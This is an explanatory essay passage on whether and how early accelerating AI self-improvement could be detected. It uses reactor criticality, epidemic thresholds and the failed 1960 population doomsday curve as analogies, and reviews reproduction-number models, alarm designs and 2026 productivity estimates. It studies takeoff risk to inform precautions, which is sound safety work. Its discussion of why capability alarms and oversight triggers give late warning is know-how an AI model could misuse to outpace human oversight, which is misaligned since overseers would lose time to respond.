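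The multiplier is the sum 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k). The same sum limited Yudkowsky's self-optimizing compiler to a total gain of 25 per cent. It is also why the count in the Chicago pile climbed and then levelled off each time George Weil pulled the rod a little further out.

| k | Final level, with a source of 100 per generation | Source divided by final level | Generations to reach 90 per cent of that level |
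|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 250 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 2,300 |

Operators plot the inverse of the count because no particular count marks k = 1. The inverse is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the critical point. In another of the handbook's examples, the detector registers 50 neutrons a second with the control rod fully in. As the rod comes out two inches at a time, the count rises to 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and 500. Dividing 50 by each count gives 0.91, 0.75, 0.58, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.10. A line through these points reaches zero at about 13 inches of withdrawal.

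The first two readings alone would have put the critical point at 22 inches, because the end of a rod has little effect at the edge of the core. Every later pair of readings gives about 13. To guard against such errors, IAEA's *Research Reactor Exercises for Higher Education Programmes* (2023) limits each step to half the remaining distance to the estimated critical point. An operator at 2 inches who believed the 22-inch estimate could have gone no further than 12 inches, about an inch short of the actual critical point. If a separate calculation gives a lower figure, the operator has to use that instead.

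The method depends on small steps and pauses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bulletin *Short Period Scrams at BWR Facilities* (1979) describes three reactors that shut down automatically during start-up because their power was rising too fast. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the count had risen from 425 to 450 a second, so its inverse had fallen by only 6 per cent. The operator kept pulling out a strongly absorbing rod, and the reactor went critical with its power growing by a factor of e every 2.8 seconds. None of the three crews had an accurate estimate beforehand of the rod position at which the reactor would go critical.

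Sometimes k also changes when nobody moves the control rods. NRC's *Unplanned Return to Criticality During Reactor Shutdown* (1992) describes three reactors that went critical in 1991 while their crews were shutting them down. The steam systems kept drawing heat, and as the water cooled, it became denser and slowed neutrons better. When the crews paused in pushing the rods in, k rose above 1. At Big Rock Point in Michigan, the operators noticed after about two minutes. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the operators anticipated this and let the power rise, expecting the heat of the reaction to stop the increase.

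In these cases, too, no distinct action took k across the threshold. But k was drifting because of the water temperature. Operators could read that temperature from an instrument, and engineers already understood its effect on k.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

In AI research, the quantity that grows can itself change the multiplication factor. Burtsev models how this could carry research past the acceleration threshold. Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen at constant quality. The scale is logarithmic, so a constant rate of increase on it means exponential growth.

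The pace of progress is the product of three terms: a baseline set by people and equipment, the ease of finding further improvements, and the feedback from AI capability as it stood one delay earlier. Whether a small improvement leads to larger ones depends on three quantities:

- Recursive gain is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in AI would speed up later research if none of the benefit were lost.
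- Operational closure is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, review, training and deployment.
- Hardening is the percentage by which the same improvement slows later research, because the remaining problems are harder.

The reproduction number is then

R = gain × share / hardening.

Suppose the gain is 1.5, the share 0.6 and the hardening 1. R is then 0.9, and the effects of an improvement fade. If the company raises the share to 0.8 by getting better at checking and adopting what its AI models produce, R becomes 1.2. The company has then crossed the threshold without a better model or more chips. The share doesn't measure autonomy, since a laboratory full of people can have a high share if it quickly adopts good suggestions from AI, and a fully automated one can have a low share if most of its results fail their tests.

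Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition from economics. They add the strengths of two feedback loops, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. In the first loop, discoveries make later discoveries easier or harder. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. In Burtsev's terms, the first loop's strength is 1 minus the hardening and the second's is the gain times the share, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when R does.

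### Why the crossing leaves so little trace

What multiplies in this model is a small lead of one research programme over an otherwise identical one. The leader loses some of it to harder problems and gains some from better AI. Write v for the pace of progress, h for hardening and D for the delay before an improvement speeds up research. Close to the threshold, the lead grows at a rate of roughly

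v × h × (R − 1) / (1 + v × h × R × D).

This rate changes smoothly from negative to positive as R passes 1. The delay slows the change but doesn't move the threshold. At R = 1 the lead stays constant, so it is the same now as it was one delay ago.

Just above the threshold, growth can be extremely slow. Burtsev's scenarios start with a pace of 1/24 a year, a hardening of 2 and a delay of six months. If R were 1.1 and these values stayed fixed, a small lead would take 87 years to double. At ten times the pace, it would take 12 years. No amount of extra effort could reduce the doubling time below 3.6 years, because the lead can multiply by at most R in each six-month delay.

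A reactor's growth rate also passes smoothly through zero. Operators notice the crossing because the neutron count stops levelling off and keeps climbing. AI capability climbs on both sides of the acceleration threshold, and only the trend in its growth rate changes. More staff or chips can also produce rapid progress while R is below 1.

In principle, researchers could make an inverse plot for AI. Suppose one of two identical programmes received a small, steady advantage from outside. If R were below 1, that programme's lead would level off at a height proportional to 1/(1 − R), which is the reactor formula with R in place of k. But with the values above and R at 0.9, the lead would take about 125 years to get roughly two-thirds of the way to its final level, and R would have changed long before then.

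Epidemiologists have run into this problem with real data. Systems near a threshold recover slowly from small disturbances, so fluctuations in case numbers should grow and last longer as an epidemic approaches the point where each infection causes one more. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, checked ten indicators of this effect in 27 European countries. In theory, nine of the ten should have risen before the second wave, but no country had more than three that rose significantly, and many indicators fell. The theory works only if outside conditions push a system across its threshold slowly compared with the time it takes to settle, and the first wave had not settled when infections began to spread faster again.

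A disease can also remain above its threshold for a long time before a large outbreak. In the model from *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* (Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues, 2016), infections keep arriving from outside, and most chains of transmission may still die out by chance even above the threshold. Chance plays no such part in Burtsev's model, but one practical consequence is the same. If falling vaccination eventually causes an epidemic, restoring the vaccination rate to its level just before the outbreak may not be enough, because the threshold was crossed earlier. Likewise, withdrawing the newest AI model once acceleration became obvious might leave R above 1.

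### Four scenarios and a finite runway

Burtsev illustrates the model with four scenarios that differ only in the recursive gain. Capability starts at 0 and has a limit of 1, which represents the most that current methods can achieve. The thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are 0.5 and 0.8. Hardening is 2/(1 − capability), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. The share starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as capability grows.

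The values of R below follow from these formulas, and the times are in years.

| Scenario | Gain | R at start | Highest R | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above threshold | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
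| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These scenarios are demonstrations with chosen parameters, not forecasts. They show that feedback can matter a great deal below the threshold. In the smooth scenario, R never exceeds 0.18, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

Only the weak scenario crosses the threshold from below. R passes 1 when capability reaches about 0.11, because the share has risen, and drops below 1 again at about 0.30, because hardening has caught up. R stays above 1 for about five years, during which the pace of progress changes by roughly 1 per cent, so capability growth looks like an ordinary exponential. AGI still arrives 11 years sooner than without feedback, because feedback limits the slowdown by the time of AGI to about 15 per cent instead of three-quarters.

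In the rapid scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI, which is less than the six-month delay. All the research between the two therefore relies on help from AI below the AGI level, so a warning tied to reaching AGI would come after the important improvements were already under way.

In the two fastest scenarios, hardening brings R back below 1 at capabilities of about 0.67 and 0.87, much as heat limited the power at Grand Gulf. Progress then continues at a slowing pace, and the capability already gained remains.

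A discovery that raised the limit could reverse this at once. In the weak scenario, R has fallen to 0.88 at a capability of 0.4. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 then would, by the same formulas, put R at 1.6. A discovery is at least a distinct event, but researchers might not know how far it had raised the limit until capability had risen much of the way to the new one.

Physical infrastructure can limit what companies deploy without changing R. In one version of the weak scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If capacity at the time of AGI is twice what AGI requires and grows continuously at 25 per cent a year, the interval between the two increases from about 12 years to 16.

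### A threshold that no company crosses alone

Companies also learn from one another, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. The joint reproduction number is 1.1, so the pair is above the threshold even though neither company would be by itself. A company that measured only its internal feedback would correctly conclude that it was below the threshold alone, but would miss that the two together were above it.

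Burtsev compares an open group of three research organisations, each below the threshold by itself, with three closed laboratories. The open group has 20 per cent less research effort and a longer delay, but it takes 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. A third case, global competition between blocs, has more effort but slower exchange. It reaches AGI first, after nine years, but then takes about 4.5 years to reach superintelligence. In each case, Burtsev assumes the strength of the exchange between organisations.

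### What the results depend on

The condition R = 1 is the most secure part of the model. It follows from comparing two opposing effects of the same improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues found it independently. But it applies only locally. When R is above 1, a small lead grows under present conditions, but growth may not keep accelerating.

The crossing from within depends on the assumption that the share rises with capability. Burtsev acknowledges that human review, experiments and secure computing could become bottlenecks as AI produces more work. If the share stayed at 0.5 in the weak scenario, R would start at 0.75 and only fall, so the research would never cross the threshold. In the two fastest scenarios, research is already above the threshold when the model starts in 2026. These scenarios show what would follow if AI research had already crossed the threshold, but they are not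 evidence that it has.

The model also assumes that acceleration ends, because it makes hardening infinite at the assumed limit. If hardening stayed constant and the gain and the share did not fall, nothing in the model would end the episode.

The 72-year interval without feedback is equally sensitive. Moving the second threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would lengthen it to 192 years. If hardening were half as strong at every level and AGI still took 24 years, the interval would be 32 years. The 24-year figure comes from expert surveys with median dates of 2047 and 2050. The experts probably expected AI to give some help with AI research, so using their dates for a world without feedback may count part of the effect twice.

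No direct estimates exist for the gain, the hardening or the way the share changes. A capability curve can't separate them, because it reflects their combined effect along with that of extra people and chips. To isolate hardening, a company would have to keep a team's size, computing power and AI tools fixed and see how much its progress slowed as the easy improvements ran out. To measure the gain, it could randomly assign teams a newer or an older model and compare their output. It would then have to trace which of the resulting improvements reached the next model, and how long they took. Measuring the effect on rival companies would require data from outside the company.

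Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for some of the missing numbers: how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They think companies could feasibly publish all of these.

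## How early a growth curve can give warning

An alarm for accelerating AI progress can be set to go off when capability reaches a chosen level or when the doubling time falls to a chosen length. Under exponential growth, each doubling after the alarm takes the same time whatever level sets it off, but under hyperbolic growth the doublings keep getting shorter, so the later the alarm goes off, the less time each further doubling takes.

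### Alarms set at a level

Suppose a company promises to take precautions once its software is ten times as efficient as it is today. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the software reaches that threshold after 14.9 months, and the next tenfold gain takes another 14.9. The table compares this with the 19-month example, in which the first doubling also takes 4.5 months but later ones get shorter. All times are in months.

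| Capability at the alarm | Alarm date, steady growth | Alarm date, hyperbolic growth | Share of the 19 months gone | Time to next tenfold gain, hyperbolic | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 14.9 | 11.3 | 59% | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 100 times | 29.9 | 15.8 | 83% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 44.8 | 17.7 | 93% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The precautions also take time to put in place. If they take three months, capability under steady growth rises about 1.6-fold in that time, whichever alarm the company chose. On the hyperbolic curve, it rises 3.5-fold after an alarm at 10 and, according to the equation, more than 2,000-fold after an alarm at 100. After an alarm at 1,000, the equation reaches infinity before the company has finished. Any delay in measuring capability shortens the warning further. Two months of tests would use up about a quarter of the time left before infinity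 at the alarm at 10, and nearly two-thirds at the alarm at 100.

Lowering the alarm threshold increases the warning time by a smaller factor than the threshold falls. On this curve, where the excess exponent, ε, is 0.39, the company has to set the threshold at about a sixth of its original level to double the time left when the alarm goes off. If ε were 0.1, it would have to set the threshold at about a thousandth.

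### Alarms set at a doubling time

On a hyperbolic curve with ε = 0.39, the time left is always about 4.2 times the current doubling time, so a company that needs six months to respond should act when the doubling time falls to about 1.4 months. In the 19-month example, capability is then 19 times its starting level. If the first doubling had taken nine months, six months' notice would have come at 114 times the starting level. An alarm set at a doubling time of 1.4 months works in both cases, while one based on capability level would need a different setting for each. The doubling-time alarm also still works if a purchase of chips speeds up the whole process, because the purchase shortens the doubling time and the time left by the same factor.

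One complication is that observers can measure only completed doublings, and the last one took longer than the next one will. The time left is only 3.2 times the length of that last doubling.

The second complication is more serious, because the doubling time that should trigger the alarm depends on ε, which nobody knows. If a company needs twelve months to respond, the alarm should go off at a doubling time of 6 months for an ε of 1, 2.8 months for 0.39 and 0.8 months for 0.1. A company that assumed 0.39 when the true value was 1 would get less than six months' notice. A company using an alarm based on speed does not need to know which level of capability is dangerous, but it still needs to know how strongly progress feeds back on itself.

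### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Fermi needed a slide rule and a few minutes to check that the reaction in his pile was growing at a constant rate. With billions of fissions a second, chance had almost no effect on the neutron count. AI research advances in fewer, larger steps, so a run of quick discoveries may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth. In their model, each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and improvements arrive at random, like clicks of a Geiger counter. The average wait between improvements stays the same under steady growth, while under accelerating growth each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by a fixed percentage. The observer records the first n waiting times and then decides, once, which process produced them.

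Li and colleagues deliberately made this test easy. The observer knows the initial rate of improvement and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. Any acceleration starts with the first improvement. The observer also sees every improvement and when it arrives.

The number of improvements needed depends on ℓ, the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. If an improvement raises capability by a fraction h, then ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h). For small ℓ, the number needed is about

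n ≈ (12z²/ℓ²)^(1/3),

where z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real acceleration. Li and colleagues call this a cube-root law. It arises because early waiting times contain almost no evidence. By the kth improvement, the arrival rate has risen by a factor whose logarithm is kℓ, and the evidence in that one waiting time grows with the square of kℓ. Added up over n improvements, the evidence grows with ℓ²n³. If each improvement adds only an eighth as much acceleration, the observer needs four times as many of them.

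The results below use ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The first, third, fifth and sixth columns come from Li and colleagues' exact calculations, not the approximate formula.

| Improvements needed | Size of each | Average months until decision | Capability at decision | Average months left | 90% range of months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1% | 6.6 | 3.6 times the start | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
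| 30 | 10% | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 9 | doubling | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.7 | 0.85 to 2.8 |
| 5 | tenfold | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

If each improvement is 1 per cent, one arrives about every two days at first, and the observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time is still left. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer recognises it only when progress is already about 11 times as fast as at the start. Ruling out acceleration takes even longer, since nine doublings take more than 40 months on average if growth is steady.

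Smaller steps would give earlier warning, but the warning time increases only slowly as the steps shrink. According to the formula, an observer who wanted to decide with 90 per cent of the time still left would have to record nearly 3,000 improvements of about 0.01 per cent each.

### Why a real observer would do worse

Real observers don't know the initial rate and have to estimate it from the same data. Li and colleagues expect this to raise the number of improvements needed by a factor of about 1.6, but have not proved it. In the 1 per cent case, the observer would then need roughly 200 improvements, and about seven and a half months would remain instead of ten.

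Acceleration is harder to detect when its strength is unknown, because a weak enough acceleration looks almost exactly like steady growth over any fixed number of improvements. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would miss such a weak acceleration about 95 per cent of the time. To design a useful test, the observer first has to decide how weak an acceleration is too weak to matter.

Repeating this test after every improvement would raise the false-alarm rate well above 5 per cent, and keeping it at 5 per cent would require a stricter standard of evidence at each step. The calculation also does not cover acceleration that begins partway through the record, after a long period of steady growth, which might happen in practice.

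Even counting improvements is hard. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. The maintainers grouped them into 372 families of related results and, a day after the release, withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer could reasonably count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas, or far fewer if only the important ones matter. Improvements to AI models are harder to count, because a company may combine hundreds of small changes in one release. Its researchers could record each change, but outsiders see only the release. Without other information, the outsiders' test can be at best as good as the insiders' test.

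Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement in AI research, so it's unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. Still, the table gives a reason to collect detailed records of small gains, even if each one is unimportant by itself.

### Why the forecast never sharpens

As a singularity gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in calendar time, but in Li and colleagues' model it stays the same share of the time left, even for an observer who knows ε exactly.

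When each improvement is a doubling, the time left is the sum of the waits for all the remaining doublings. Each wait is on average 0.763 times as long as the one before, so the first few make up most of the total. If one of those is unusually long, the later waits are too short to offset it. After each doubling, the remaining process has the same form as before, but every expected wait is 0.763 times as long. The expected time left and the error in predicting it therefore both shrink by that factor.

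The standard deviation of the time left is always about 37 per cent of its expected value. When the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away on average, with a 90 per cent range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. When the expected doubling time is one month, the average is 4.2 months, with a range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. The top of the range is about 3.3 times the bottom in both cases.

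Smaller improvements make the date more predictable, because chance averages out over many of them. Starting from the same growth rate, improvements of 1 per cent give a range of 15.5 to 17.9 months, while tenfold improvements give a range of 6.9 to 57 months. The date is less predictable when improvements vary in size than when they are equal and give the same average.

A planner who wants a 95 per cent chance of having a response ready in time has to prepare for the short end of the range. With doubling-sized improvements, there is a 5 per cent chance that the time left is less than 2.15 times the expected doubling time. A response that takes twelve months therefore has to start while a doubling is still expected to take 12/2.15, or about 5.6 months. A planner who used the average time left would wait until the expected doubling time had fallen to 2.8 months, half as long.

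By this standard, the 19-month example starts too late. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the planner should have started responding during the previous doubling, which would have taken 5.9 months on the same curve.

In every row of the table of detection results, the time left at the decision averages less than twelve months. If progress follows this model from this starting point, a twelve-month response that waits for statistical proof of acceleration will, on average, finish too late. To finish in time, it has to begin on weaker evidence, which risks reacting to an acceleration that isn't there.

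All of this assumes that ε is known. To show what happens when it isn't, Li and colleagues turned one of the published intervals for the returns ratio, r, 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above the threshold of 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The average time is infinite, because values of ε close to zero produce very long waits. An average date is therefore meaningless, and a forecast has to give a range or a probability of arrival by a certain year.

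### What a finite record cannot settle

Proving that growth is accelerating would not prove that a singularity will follow, because the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers every level of capability, and any record stops at some level. Suppose capability follows the hyperbolic curve until it reaches a thousand times its starting value. If the growth rate stays constant from then on, there is no singularity. Capability could also grow at a constant rate up to the same point and only then begin to accelerate towards infinity. In each case, the record up to that point would be the same with or without a later singularity, so no statistical method could tell which will follow without an assumption about the form of the curve.

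Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent shows how easily a short record can mislead. If that pattern continued, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year without heading for a singularity. Now suppose the three readings had been 10, 15 and 30 per cent. On a hyperbolic curve, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line, and these readings fit one exactly. It reaches zero in the fourth month, which would be the singularity. The two forecasts for month four are 40 per cent growth and infinity, and they depend on a difference of five percentage points in one reading. (The second curve has an ε of about 3.3, far above the estimates for AI research, so it is an illustration and not a realistic case.)

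Measures of AI capability are much too rough to rule out an error of that size. Ord notes that the long-run behaviour of these feedback loops is extremely sensitive near the borderline, so measurements close to it will do little to predict what comes next.

Ord suggests measuring how strongly the speed of improvement responds to capability, whether that response is strengthening or weakening, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall. The last is the most useful for ruling out a singularity, because engineers can study the steps in a training run and estimate how short each could become without extrapolating a growth curve.

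### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues forecast that the world's population would become infinite in 66 years, a span long enough to show how such a forecast fails. They used 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that a larger population might grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate, so they let the growth rate vary with a power of the population. Biologists usually assumed instead that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles.

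*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their fitted curve as

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

This corresponds to an ε of 1.01. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent, which is small for a formula with three adjustable numbers fitted to a record of nearly two thousand years.

The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was a joke. Cohen also pointed out that the paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The central estimate does happen to fall in mid-November.

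Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected society to develop a control mechanism, a kind of thermostat for population, before the date at which his equation makes the population infinite. The curve showed what would happen without such a mechanism.

The three also worked out how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. As a share of the time then left, these errors are about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon. Von Foerster's own margin in 1960, about ten years, was also about a seventh. These errors come from fitting a curve, not from the randomness that Li and colleagues study, but here too forecasts made closer to the date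 were only a little more accurate relative to the time left.

### When the forecast failed

The table compares the fitted curve with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
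| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14 | 1.0 |

Growth fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, a few years after its peak. The population itself did not fall below the curve until the mid-1990s. For about twenty years, anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the forecast was doing well, or was even too cautious. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". As late as 1994, halfway from the paper to its date, the population was ahead of the prediction, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

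The two measures respond at different speeds because a total adds up all past growth. After a period of unusually fast growth, the total stays high for years even if growth has slowed. For the same reason, a level of AI capability would be as slow to show that an acceleration had begun as to show that one had ended.

Later writers disagree about when the population left its hyperbolic path. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, puts the start of the change at about 1950. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to fail around 1993. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reported no clearly observable deviation fifty years after the forecast.

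Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of curve. *Hominid evolution* used a hyperbola with a later singularity, around 2040. That curve gives 8 billion people for 2010, about 15 per cent too many, an error that is easy to overlook on a graph covering thousands of years. For 2026 it gives 17 billion, while TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual figure at about 8.3 billion.

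The good fit left the date uncertain, because a later singularity with a different exponent can follow the same data almost equally well. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, using exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, even a date near 2100 gives a reasonable fit with an exponent of 1.17.

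Yakovenko recommends plotting the inverse of population against time instead. If the exponent is 1, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, much like the inverse neutron counts that reactor operators plot as they approach k = 1. The line for world population was nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030, and then bent away from zero.

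A similar graph for AI could plot the doubling time instead of the inverse population. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity, whatever the value of ε. Under steady exponential growth, it stays level. A line that bends away from zero would be an early sign that growth was ceasing to be hyperbolic. This sign appeared for world population around 1970, when the doubling time began to lengthen. But a straight line so far would not show that the doubling time will keep falling.

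### Why it failed, and whether AI would differ

The immediate cause was that people chose to have fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for" that possibility. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

The curve would have failed soon anyway. By Shendruk's figures, it required the population's doubling time to fall to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that people cannot reproduce that fast even with unlimited resources. The essay takes a doubling per generation as the maximum, which is too strict because large families can do better, but some limit certainly exists. If every woman raised six children and a generation lasted 27 years, the population would triple each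 generation and double every 17 years. The curve required faster growth than that from about 1993.

The first of these causes may not apply to AI. Richer societies stopped turning their extra output into more people, but an AI company that makes its software more efficient can run more copies on the same chips, and has a commercial reason to do so. The second applies directly, because it is the minimum generation time that Ord describes. That limit was obvious in advance for people, but nobody knows where it is for AI research, and it may be far enough away to allow a long period of acceleration first.

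### What the long-run record shows

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbola. More people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea, and the better technology that results supports a larger population. In Kremer's equations, both population and productivity grew hyperbolically. He also had evidence that did not depend on fitting one curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated several populations. Thousands of years later, the regions that had started with more people and land had the more advanced technology.

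Kremer's work makes it more plausible that growth can feed on itself for a very long time, but it does not make a date easier to predict, because the strength of the feedback can change. Even the type of growth differs between later fits. Nielsen divides the past two million years into three hyperbolic stages, with transitions between 46,000 and 27,000 BC and around AD 510. In that account, the last stage would have reached a singularity in 2037 if it had continued. Yakovenko, who starts in 10,000 BC, finds exponential growth until about 3000 BC, a slow acceleration until about AD 1700, and a much faster hyperbolic rise after that. The early population figures are reconstructions with large errors, so both descriptions may be compatible with what happened.

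Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The population has probably reached that number already, although the World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly below other estimates. The United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s. The new curve fits the past better than the failed one because it bends at the right place, but that doesn't make its forecast reliable.

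The 1960 forecast failed because growth slowed, but a forecast can also fail because growth speeds up. Yakovenko's curve for the years up to 1700 has its singularity in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year began to follow a path about four times as steep, a change that Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This moved the projected singularity 1,100 years earlier, to 2030. Someone who had fitted the earlier curve in 1690, with perfect data and the right formula, would have expected more than a thousand years of warning.

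## What measurements of AI research show in 2026

Growth curves give late and unreliable warning, so several groups tried in 2026 to measure the feedback in AI research directly. Capability scores alone can't measure it, because extra chips and staff raise them too. Acceleration depends on how much more productive research becomes when the models improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes better agents from a better procedure for building them. A system can build better and better agents with a fixed procedure, so better agents aren't evidence that the procedure has improved.

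### The 15 per cent condition

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made the most complete attempt to work out the total feedback in AI research. They draw the research as a diagram of quantities linked by arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity at its head changes when the quantity at its tail rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total feedback. For example, if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raised capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.3 per cent, the loop through capability would have a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

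To apply this to real data, they rewrite the condition as a product:

returns ratio × gain in research productivity per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Across many models, doubling the computing used for training has added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number, because the same chips then do twice as much useful training. On that assumption, one point corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 15 per cent. They set the returns ratio, r, at 1.

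When r is 1, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency makes new ideas harder to find by just enough to cancel a 15 per cent gain in research productivity. The growth rate therefore stays the same if the efficiency gain makes research 15 per cent more productive, and rises if it does more than that. So acceleration sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

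Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By their account, estimates from that time of how much AI sped up engineers varied but were not conclusively above zero, and one influential study found that AI slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026 with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. An average of 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

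Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average is probably below 9 per cent. Even at 9 per cent, the three quantities multiply to only about 0.56, which would also be Burtsev's reproduction number. If Anthropic had stopped adding staff and chips, and β were about 1, each doubling of efficiency would have taken about 36 per cent longer than the one before.

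### How firm the estimate is

The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, but the condition applies to the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, research would have been close to the threshold by the end, even though the average was well below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but could become so soon.

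The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate reviewed, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent estimate. At the lowest estimate of efficiency growth, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

A fixed stock of chips could raise the threshold further. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some new methods may help only when a company also trains on more chips. In the most extreme case, better algorithms would at some point stop helping without more computing power, and capability would level off. The exchange rate of one point for 15 per cent more efficiency comes from a period when companies were increasing both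 efficiency and computing power.

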